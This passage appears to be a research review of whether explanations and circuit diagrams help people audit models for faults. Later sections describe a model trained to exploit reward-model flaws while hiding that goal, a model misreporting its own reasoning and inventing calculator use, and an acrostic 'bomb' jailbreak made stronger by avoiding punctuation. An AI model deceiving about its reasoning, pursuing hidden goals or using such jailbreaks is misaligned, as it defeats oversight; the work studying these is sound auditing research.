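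The researchers planted three cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, using a small network and a ResNet-50. A model counted as faulty if adding the cue to a picture switched its answer to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median recommendation from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

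| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty models. Without a warning, people with heat maps or the concept test gave faulty models a median of 3, neither a recommendation nor a rejection. They gave sound models a median one point higher, while people with no explanation did not distinguish between faulty and sound models. The explanations may therefore have raised doubts without giving people enough reason to reject the faulty models. The warning also lowered the median for sound models in two of the four rows, including the concept test's, so part of its effect was probably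 general suspicion. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to calculate a hit rate or false-alarm rate.

A warning matters because the auditor must already suspect the fault to give any of these three methods the right input. A heat map can colour only what is in the picture, so the auditor has to choose a tagged X-ray from the category the model links with the tag. The user of the concept test, TCAV, has to supply example pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags. The test finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates these examples from other pictures, then measures how the output responds to a change in that direction. Someone who tests only medical concepts will get scores only for those concepts, and the researchers found that these scores did not differ significantly between a sound model and a faulty one. The ranking of training pictures brings up tagged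 pictures only if the user starts from a tagged one.

Heat maps from a faulty model differ somewhat from those of a sound one even when the cue is absent. On hand X-rays without a tag, the two models' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four map types. But an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

Confirming a suspicion can also be difficult, because a heat map may highlight a cue that the model ignores. The researchers compared SmoothGrad's maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map in which only the tag is coloured.

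| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, which relies on the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Sound model, which ignores the tag | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

On knees and dogs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the sound model as for the faulty one. An auditor who suspected the tag would probably have taken either model's maps as confirmation. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes tests with watermarks, argues that what explanations highlight depends on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. A better check is to remove the tag and see whether the model's answer changes, much as researchers test an attribution graph by suppressing features. By contrast, the maps barely highlighted the blurred background even when the model relied on it, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.35.

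Heatmaps of ordinary pictures can sometimes reveal a cue that nobody suspected. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on pictures in which a white square in one corner always meant "automobile". Its accuracy was 98% on test pictures with the square but 63% on pictures without it. Even on pictures without the square, the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map was in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler map. An auditor who had not thought of a marker could still notice that the model kept focusing on an empty corner. This works only if the cue is always in the same place, and nobody tested whether people would notice the pattern.

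Software can also do some of the searching. SpRAy, a method described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), groups the heat maps of many inputs to reveal the different strategies a model uses, so an auditor can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Another method, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and tests each one as a possible concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, it isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of pictures and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

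One advantage of an attribution graph over the concept test is that the auditor doesn't have to name concepts in advance, because the transcoder has learned its features from data. The graph could therefore show a cue the auditor didn't suspect, but only if the prompt contains the cue, the transcoder has a feature for it and pruning doesn't remove that feature. The auditor would then have to recognise the model's use of the cue as a fault.

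### Where a model looks and what it finds there

People can discover an unsuspected cue if it is visible in enough of the examples they see. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 1,150 people recruited online could learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, with different pictures each time, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. Some also saw heat maps while studying. Nobody saw them during the tests, so predicting well required learning something general about the model. One group saw placebo maps, which showed the parts of each picture that naturally attract the eye and were unrelated to the classifier.

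The three scenarios each had about 30 people per group. In one, an InceptionV1 classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the picture. It was wrong about half of the pictures shown, so being able to tell the animals apart did not help participants predict its answers. In another, participants tried to work out how a classifier told apart the leaves of two plant families that non-experts find hard to distinguish. The last used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

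| Correct predictions in the last test | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Placebo map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Over the three tests, people who studied Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves made about a third more correct predictions than people with no maps. This is strong evidence that an explanation can help people understand a flaw. The best maps for leaves gave a smaller but significant improvement of about 13%. None of the six types of map tested helped significantly with the foxes.

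The design of the husky experiment may explain why its result seems to conflict with the finding that people fail to reject models with unsuspected cues. The background was large and appeared in every picture, and participants had only two categories to compare. They also had to predict answers, not decide whether the model was good enough to use, and someone can learn that a classifier depends on snow without concluding that it is unfit for sale.

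The researchers examined why the fox maps failed. These maps were no less faithful or more complex than those in the other scenarios, and faithfulness did not predict which types of map people found useful. The best predictor was how similar the two categories' highlighted regions looked. If a map colours the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader learns that the model uses the ears, but not whether it responds to their shape, size or colour. Three scenarios are too few to establish this explanation, but it is plausible.

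The same problem occurs with text. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw which words had led a classifier to label a review fake. They often invented reasons for these words that had no basis in the classifier's behaviour. When a language model described broader patterns in the wording, they considered those patterns instead and relied on the classifier more selectively. These findings come from participants' accounts of their reasoning, not from a count of the errors they caught.

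Circuit diagrams could improve on heat maps here, because a label such as "pointed ears" describes what the model has detected, which readers of a heat map have to guess. This helps only if the label is right, and readers may not think to question a wrong one.

### Choosing the better of two models

Developers also use explanations to choose between models. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 43 people who had some machine learning experience, one of whom they later excluded. Participants studied 32 examples of the behaviour of two ResNet-18 classifiers, both meant to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one of the classifiers on pictures of cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants then had to say which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures.

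One group had no explanations. Others had SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or "oracle" maps, which the researchers made by highlighting parts of the picture according to simple rules. The difference between the two models' oracle maps always indicated the correct choice. The researchers meant the oracle maps to show the most that any heat map could achieve.

| Heat map | Correct choices with maps only on the examples | Correct choices with maps on the examples and test pictures |
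|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps were right 67.8% of the time, and no other group's accuracy differed significantly from theirs after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But each group had only about six people, and the margins of error were around 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

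The oracle result is more informative than these comparisons. Anyone who had worked out the rule behind the oracle maps could have chosen correctly every time, but participants who saw them still chose wrongly in about a quarter of cases. People can miss the answer in an explanation, at least if nobody teaches them how to read it.

Participants with the oracle were somewhat better at describing the fault. Five of the 12 mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six people without maps and three of the 24 with ordinary maps. The participants with the oracle still did not make significantly better choices, perhaps because they considered the fault minor.

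In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. Blurring made no difference if the model had detected no train or bus in the original picture. Five of the six people without maps described this simple pattern, but only three of the 24 with ordinary maps did. People who had a map for every picture mostly described interpreting the maps one at a time, and the researchers suspect that this distracted them from the overall pattern. The groups are small, but the risk of distraction seems greater with attribution graphs, because an auditor could spend hours on one graph and miss a flaw that would be obvious from reading 50 of the model's answers.

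Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a much larger experiment with a placebo. They recruited 796 people online and showed them pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model was less accurate. In each of ten trials, participants had to choose which model would do better in the real world.

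Bar charts showed how much weight each model gave to details such as the number of bedrooms. For some participants, the bars came from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each detail contributed to a prediction. Others saw the weights of simple ridge and lasso regression models. The placebo group saw random bars. Half of the conditions used 19 numerical details, and the other half added eight more details, mostly yes-or-no categories.

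| Source of the bars | Correct choices, 19 details | Correct choices, extra details |
|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |

The placebo group scored 60.2% with bars that carried no information, while guessing would give 50%. Without this group, a score of 60% could have been mistaken for a benefit of the explanations. The display also showed each model's error, and the researchers suspect that people chose the model with the lower error, despite instructions not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right in five of the ten trials with 19 details and six of the ten with extra details, which closely matches the placebo results.

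On the data with extra details, SHAP added about 9 points compared with the placebo, and ridge regression took away more than 13. On the simpler data, all three genuine explanations were within 6 points of the placebo. The researchers varied the number of bars from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that fewer bars helped. Simplifying a circuit diagram may make its paths easier to trace, but this result suggests that it won't necessarily help people judge the model.

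### Newer tests with language models

A language model's outputs can also reveal its defect, as the dog classifiers' wrong predictions did, because the model may describe the rule it follows when asked. If questioning the model is enough to reveal the rule, an apparent benefit from looking inside it may come only from better questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by planting a rule in a model and then training the model to explain the true rule, to explain a false one, or to give no explanation.

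Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people's understanding of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants saw its answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as the same question about a sports car. They did this first without GPT-4's written explanation and then with it. Accuracy among the 28 participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that practice alone could explain, though their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

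The same explanations seemed to help language models far more than they helped the human participants. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison is rough, because the AI judges could decline to answer whereas the people had to guess. Even so, experimenters who test explanations on AI judges could greatly overestimate how much those explanations help people.

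The experiment that comes closest to using circuit diagrams is in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). The judge, a language model (Qwen3-14B), saw the features that contributed most to a model's output and had to decide whether that model had a planted bias involving toxic comments. The judge's instructions named the bias. The calculated value of the information increased from one feature to three and then levelled off, so a diagram with only a few features may be enough for a question like this. The features therefore contained useful information about a suspected fault, but the experiment didn't test whether a person would notice the fault unprompted.

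People can also overlook a serious fault when other information makes a model look good. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) presented a discriminatory model that predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam. All participants saw a candidate's profile, the model's decision and basic facts about the model's origin, and some also saw accuracy statistics. As the title indicates, this kind of extra information led people to support the model more than it deserved. An attribution graph could have a similar effect if its technical detail impresses an auditor who can't interpret it.

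### When explanations have helped

Explanations have worked best when they directed people to a particular kind of fault. The concept test helped participants who knew that spurious cues were possible. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in parole decisions from explanations that dealt directly with fairness. The researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the explanations to control the amount of bias, so people might respond differently to a real system. An auditor who has a particular path to look for in a circuit diagram would be in a similar position to the participants in these studies.

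People who don't already suspect a fault need to see it repeatedly, as they did with the huskies and wolves. An auditor might therefore learn more from simple diagrams of 15 varied prompts than from a detailed diagram of one. Comparing the suspect model with a sound version, where one exists, would also help, because a feature that seems unremarkable in one diagram may stand out if it is missing from the other.

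The reader also has to understand the explanation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that when people saw visual explanations of biased models, higher comprehension went with lower trust. Lower trust is the right response to a biased model, so this suggests that people who understand an explanation can use it to recognise a fault. An experiment that also included fair models could test whether understanding an explanation just makes people more suspicious of any model.

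## What people have found by examining circuits

In the experiments with defective models, people mostly looked at heat maps. Interpretability researchers have also found faults by examining circuits, but with tools they had built and in cases they had chosen. In the experiment closest to an audit, from 2024, researchers inspected the features in a circuit, removed the ones that seemed wrong and measured whether the model improved.

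### Removing a gender bias with SHIFT

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing a model's reliance on irrelevant information. They tested it on a classifier that read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They had deliberately trained the classifier on misleading data, in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier consisted of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and a simple final layer trained on the model's internal activity.

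The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It gave the right profession for 61.9% of them, but it answered "professor" for men and "nurse" for women 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

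SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the final layer on the same data.

The features came from sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, describe a model's activity using a small number of active features. The importance of a feature is the change in the classifier's error when the feature is set to zero:

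effect = m(feature set to zero) − m(feature unchanged)

Here m is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. If switching off a feature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, m rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the effect is about 0.4. The researchers estimated these effects from the slope of m instead of switching off each feature in turn. They kept the 67 features with an average effect above 0.1.

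For each of the 67 features, they read the passages where it was most active and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant, including one that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The 12 they kept included a feature for nursing terms such as "RN".

The final version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) added a test on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, in which the researchers removed 43 of 46 features. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time.

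| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
| Features removed, chosen by people (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
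| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Oracle: classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining, both classifiers were as accurate as the oracle, and the bias did not return even though the retraining data still contained it.

The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could understand almost none of them. They chose the neurons in the table using the balanced data, which SHIFT did not have, and still got much worse results. In a separate exercise, people with a background in machine learning rated how easy various features and neurons were to interpret. Features from the biography circuit averaged 81.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for random features and 36.0 for important neurons. People can therefore make more use of features than of neurons, but the features in this circuit were also unusually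 easy to understand.

### What the judges knew

Marks and colleagues themselves judged the features. They do not report how many people took part or how often the judges agreed, and they acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators. The people who rated interpretability did not help decide what to remove.

The judges also knew what flaw to expect, because they had planted it. The paper presents SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. Someone told only that the classifier should recognise professions might well have become suspicious after reading dozens of features for "she", "he" and women's names, but the experiment didn't test this.

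It is also hard to tell how much the judges' decisions contributed. They rejected 82% of the features in the Pythia circuit and 93% in the Gemma circuit, so someone who rejected almost everything would have made many of the same choices. The random features in the table don't control for this. Removing them changed almost nothing, which suggests that the researchers drew them from everything the autoencoders had learned and that few of them mattered to this task. Removing 55 of the 67 Pythia circuit features at random would have been a more informative control. Still, the judges' choices worked about as well as those made using the balanced data for Pythia, though less well for Gemma.

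SHIFT also did not use the links between features. The method selected each feature for its own effect on the answer, and the judges considered each one separately, so they could have worked from a list. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can recognise irrelevant features, but not that a circuit diagram helps them do so.

### Deleting words instead of features

The bias in this experiment was easy to remove by other means. The 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on what remained. The classifier was 93.7% accurate when it used an early layer of Pythia, but only 86.5% accurate with the layer used in the original experiment.

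The author also switched off only the ten features that responded directly to the input words, which brought accuracy to 85.6%, close to the 88.5% that SHIFT achieved by removing 55 features. Most of the improvement could therefore come from features for individual words. Flattery and deception have no fixed vocabulary, so success with this classifier is weak evidence that SHIFT would work on them.

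A commenter on the post accepted the criticism but pointed out that someone has to know about a bias before deleting the words that cause it, whereas SHIFT could reveal one that nobody had noticed. This would be the method's main advantage for an auditor, but it has not been tested because the judges already knew about the bias.

Later work has used larger models. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected features in Gemma-2-9B and reduced its racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising the demographic associations of names. They compared two methods of calculating which features to switch off, so their results measure how well such edits work, not what a person can find by reading a circuit.

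### Stated reasoning and the actual computation

Lindsey and colleagues examined whole attribution graphs, including the links. In one case, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The researchers had already traced this sum and found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate total, so they knew what a correct description would contain and wanted to see whether the model could give one. Their graph for the answer in the conversation showed the same features as before, not the method the model had described. Nobody could have discovered this mismatch from the reply alone, because the stated method is valid and gives the right answer.

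The researchers also tested one of the features in an unrelated setting. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. The volume number was 36 and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, which add up to 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the arithmetic its label describes.

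In the cosine example, the researchers already suspected that the model was working backwards from the user's suggested answer, and the graph showed them how. They then suppressed the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5, and each time the model's response moved away from its original 0.8.

Their other test, changing the suggested answer, requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone who could prompt the model could have discovered that its working depended on the hint. The graph also explained how the model used the hint, but not why it used the hint at all, because the method does not trace what causes attention.

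The researchers also examined a version of the problem without a hint. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, so the claim was plainly false even without the graph as evidence. The graph added weaker evidence about where the number had come from. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in it and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

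### A model with a hidden goal

In the case most relevant to safety, another team had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to keep this goal secret. Reward models are systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned about the supposed flaws from documents describing a fictional study. According to the documents, reward models favoured recipes containing chocolate, for example, and poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself.

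Lindsey and colleagues knew about the goal and looked for features related to it. One was active on text about the fictional study and, to their surprise, in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same 100 questions or statements without conversation formatting, it was active in only one.

They then made graphs for three suspicious responses and tested each by suppressing the features related to the reward-model flaws:

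- After a one-line poem, the model added a verse about writing it. Suppression reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime. Suppression reduced the share of responses that did this from 42% to 6%. Another 56% had urged the user to vote, and none did so after suppression.
- When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppression changed the answer to "vegetables".

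The soup graph is the most instructive for an auditor. The path from the flaw-related features to "Chocolate" was weaker than the paths from features active in ordinary recipes, such as features for herbs. The researchers concluded that training had also given the model a direct tendency to recommend chocolate in recipes. Yet suppressing the flaw-related features was enough to change the answer, so an auditor who dismissed the weak path could have been wrong.

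It is unclear whether someone who knew nothing about the goal would have found it. A feature that is active in every conversation stands out, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for such features to audit a model's most deeply ingrained traits. But the transcoder was trained partly on the documents about the fictional study, which made a recognisable feature more likely. A goal that no document described might not have a recognisable feature.

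### Unexpected findings

In some other cases, the graphs contradicted the researchers' expectations, so they were not simply reading their own hypotheses into the graphs. They expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the final word of a rhyming couplet only when it got there. But when the first line ended with "grab it", the graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. Changing those features at the line break altered the ending, while the same change at other points had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated.

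They also studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The prompt contained the word "bomb", hidden in the initial letters of other words, and a request for instructions on making one. The model spelled out the word, gave some information and refused only in the next sentence. In the graph, separate sets of features supplied the letters, and nothing combined them into the idea of a bomb. This suggests that the model had not identified the hidden word at the start.

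Features for the start of a new sentence appeared to help trigger the refusal, so the researchers asked the model not to use punctuation. This made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. They had used the graph to find a weakness that they could confirm from the model's outputs.

In the same case, the effect of suppressing the new-sentence features depended on whether the researchers held attention fixed. When they did, the model mostly refused directly, without first writing "However". When they let attention change, it continued to comply. The important mechanism was in the attention patterns, which the graph did not include, and an auditor who ran only the first test would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The graph also didn't show why the model had not started refusing as soon as it wrote "BOMB". To investigate that, the researchers had to look for features that were inactive or only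 weakly active.

### What links add to a list of features

Links between features were useful in several of these cases. A list of features for the soup answer would have included both the flaw-related and the recipe features, and a reader who knew about the hidden goal could easily have attributed the answer entirely to that goal. The link weights showed that the recipe features contributed more. In the jailbreak, the important finding was that the letters were never combined, which concerns how features connect rather than which ones are present.

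Marks and colleagues give another example from Pythia-70M. They used software to group similar predictions. In one group, the model predicted "to", as in "asked to" or "direct the user to". The circuit for this group had two largely separate routes, although the predictions looked like one behaviour. One route started from words that can come directly before "to", and the other from the objects of verbs, such as "the user".

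In other cases, a list of features might have been almost as useful as a diagram. The cosine graph contained a feature that the researchers labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8". Anyone who saw that label next to the model's answer would have had a strong clue that the model was working backwards. In the soup example, a table of the features that contributed most to "Chocolate", with their weights, would have shown much of what the diagram did.

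No one appears to have tested whether the links between features help auditors by giving some people the graph and others only the features. The examples suggest that links matter most when an auditor wants to know which of several possible causes produced a response, or whether the model combined two pieces of information. They may matter less when the auditor is looking for a feature that should not be there, as the SHIFT judges were.

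### Why these successes do not give a hit rate

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and a biased sample, chosen partly because their tools worked on them. The examples therefore can't give a hit rate, which also depends on the faults that auditors miss. Three published successes could come from four attempts or from 300.

The researchers estimated that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts. This figure does not measure how often they caught faults, because most of those prompts were not known to involve one, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as satisfying.

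The researchers also did not measure how often they would raise false alarms in a blind test that mixed sound models with models that had hidden goals. False alarms are a risk because the graphs are complex enough that someone could find a suspicious path in a sound model, especially after being told that something might be wrong. Interventions reduce this risk, since changing a path that the model doesn't use should not affect its output.

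The researchers were also among the few people with much practice reading these graphs, so other auditors would probably find less with the same tools. The case studies don't compare what these experts found with what they would have found by questioning the model for the same amount of time. Some faults are easy to expose with a few well-chosen prompts, as the changed hints in the cosine example show.

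The case studies show that a person can sometimes use a graph to find a mechanism that is not apparent from the model's answers, and then confirm it by experiment. One good example is enough to establish this, but not to estimate how often an auditor would succeed.

### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a direct trial, in which people with and without circuit diagrams of a language model do the same auditing task. *Vipera* (2025) is similar in some ways. Its participants used a graph to help them audit AI image generators, but the graph showed what was in the generated pictures, not the generators' internal computation.

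Participants disagreed about how much the graph helped. One found it more useful for human characters and biases than for minor details. A few misunderstood the task and criticised the graph or the software that labelled the pictures, instead of the image generator the tutorial had told them to audit. Many noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting wrong results. Auditors who use circuit diagrams with machine-written labels could also end up trusting wrong results.

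Without a trial, nobody knows whether circuit diagrams help most auditors, make no difference or waste time they could use to test the model in other ways. The absence of a trial isn't evidence that the diagrams don't help, because a trial with enough participants and enough faulty and sound models would be expensive. Experts need hours to understand a single graph, and few people know how to read one. Auditors who find a suspicious path can check it with an intervention, but those who find nothing have no such check and no measured hit rate from which to estimate the chance that a fault is still there.

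## Why an explanation can raise trust without raising accuracy

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a circuit diagram may trust the model more than before, even if the diagram was unlikely to reveal a fault. No experiment appears to have measured this effect for circuit diagrams, but several have measured it for other kinds of explanation.

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each output. Adding an explanation raises the share of right outputs the reviewer accepts from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong outputs the reviewer accepts from 40% to 80%. The table shows the results for 100 outputs.

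| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 76 | 76 |
| Share of faults missed | 40% | 80% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 11% | 18% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 0.44 |

With the explanation, the reviewer accepts eight more correct outputs and eight more wrong ones, so decision accuracy stays at 76% while the number of missed faults doubles. A study that measured only accuracy would show no effect from the explanation.

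If the acceptance rates stay the same but only 2% of outputs are wrong, the explanation raises accuracy from 79.6% to 88.6%, because nearly all the extra outputs the reviewer accepts are right. The reviewer still misses twice as many faults as without the explanation.

### Overtrust in a system that draws its queries

In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched people use LinkQ, a system that shows diagrams alongside its answers. LinkQ searches knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as a network of things and the relations between them. A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, and LinkQ runs the query and summarises the results.

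One of its diagrams shows which stage of this process the system has reached. Another shows the query as a graph, so that users can see which facts the system will look up. Both show the system's steps rather than the language model's internal computation, so this is not evidence about circuit diagrams.

All 14 participants had worked with knowledge graphs and language models. The researchers told them that LinkQ made mistakes, showed them an example of an unexpected result and marked everything the language model had written with warning icons. They deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

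Seven participants followed links to the sources of an answer, and five checked it against related facts. Four accepted answers without checking them. People with more experience with knowledge graphs studied the drawing of the query and tended to believe the answer if the drawing matched what they expected, even when the answer was wrong. Before running the query, one was certain that the answer would be right.

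Some participants found excuses for wrong answers. When LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one remembered that the film was old but suggested that its recent sequel might have won. When LinkQ wrongly found no security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

Participants liked the diagram of the process's stages best, and the researchers think it contributed most to their overtrust. Participants could see from it which stage the system was in, such as searching the database or writing a query, but not whether the system was doing that correctly. An attribution graph can have the same effect on an auditor who takes an orderly sequence of steps as a sign that the steps are sound.

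The study shows that experienced people can overtrust a system despite warnings. But every participant had the diagrams, so people might have trusted the same answers just as much without them. Three of the 14 participants had also helped with the early design of the system.

### Advice with and without an explanation

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) included comparison groups. They noted that the AI in earlier studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would improve their accuracy, whether or not they understood its reasons. They therefore chose cases on which their AI, an early language model called RoBERTa, was about as accurate as a person.

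The experiment had 1,626 online participants. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT), with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Participants were in groups of about 100. Some groups worked without the AI, and others saw its recommendation and how confident it was. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

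The AI's advice helped, but explanations did not add a significant benefit on any task. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw the words that most supported its answer.

The explanations had a larger effect in cases where the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining only its chosen answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. The researchers suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they found out after every review whether they had been right. An auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour rarely gets such feedback.

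Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations like those chatbots usually give. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone or with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers prepared all the responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

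| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

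Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, but people caught fewer errors. Only sources given without an explanation clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. These sources were genuine and mostly accurate, so people could use them to check the answer without relying on the AI.

The explanations also made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, but only 28% of the time when it explained the wrong answer. An auditor who reacted to a circuit diagram this way would stop investigating too early.

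*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise in reliance without a detectable rise in accuracy. In the study, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

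People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased people's willingness to follow wrong predictions at least as much as their willingness to follow right ones, so they were no better at choosing which to follow.

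Other studies have found similar results. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on rules or on the importance of each input often do not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone. In tests of visual reasoning, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, with no significant differences among the kinds of extra support.

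### When people can see how the whole model works

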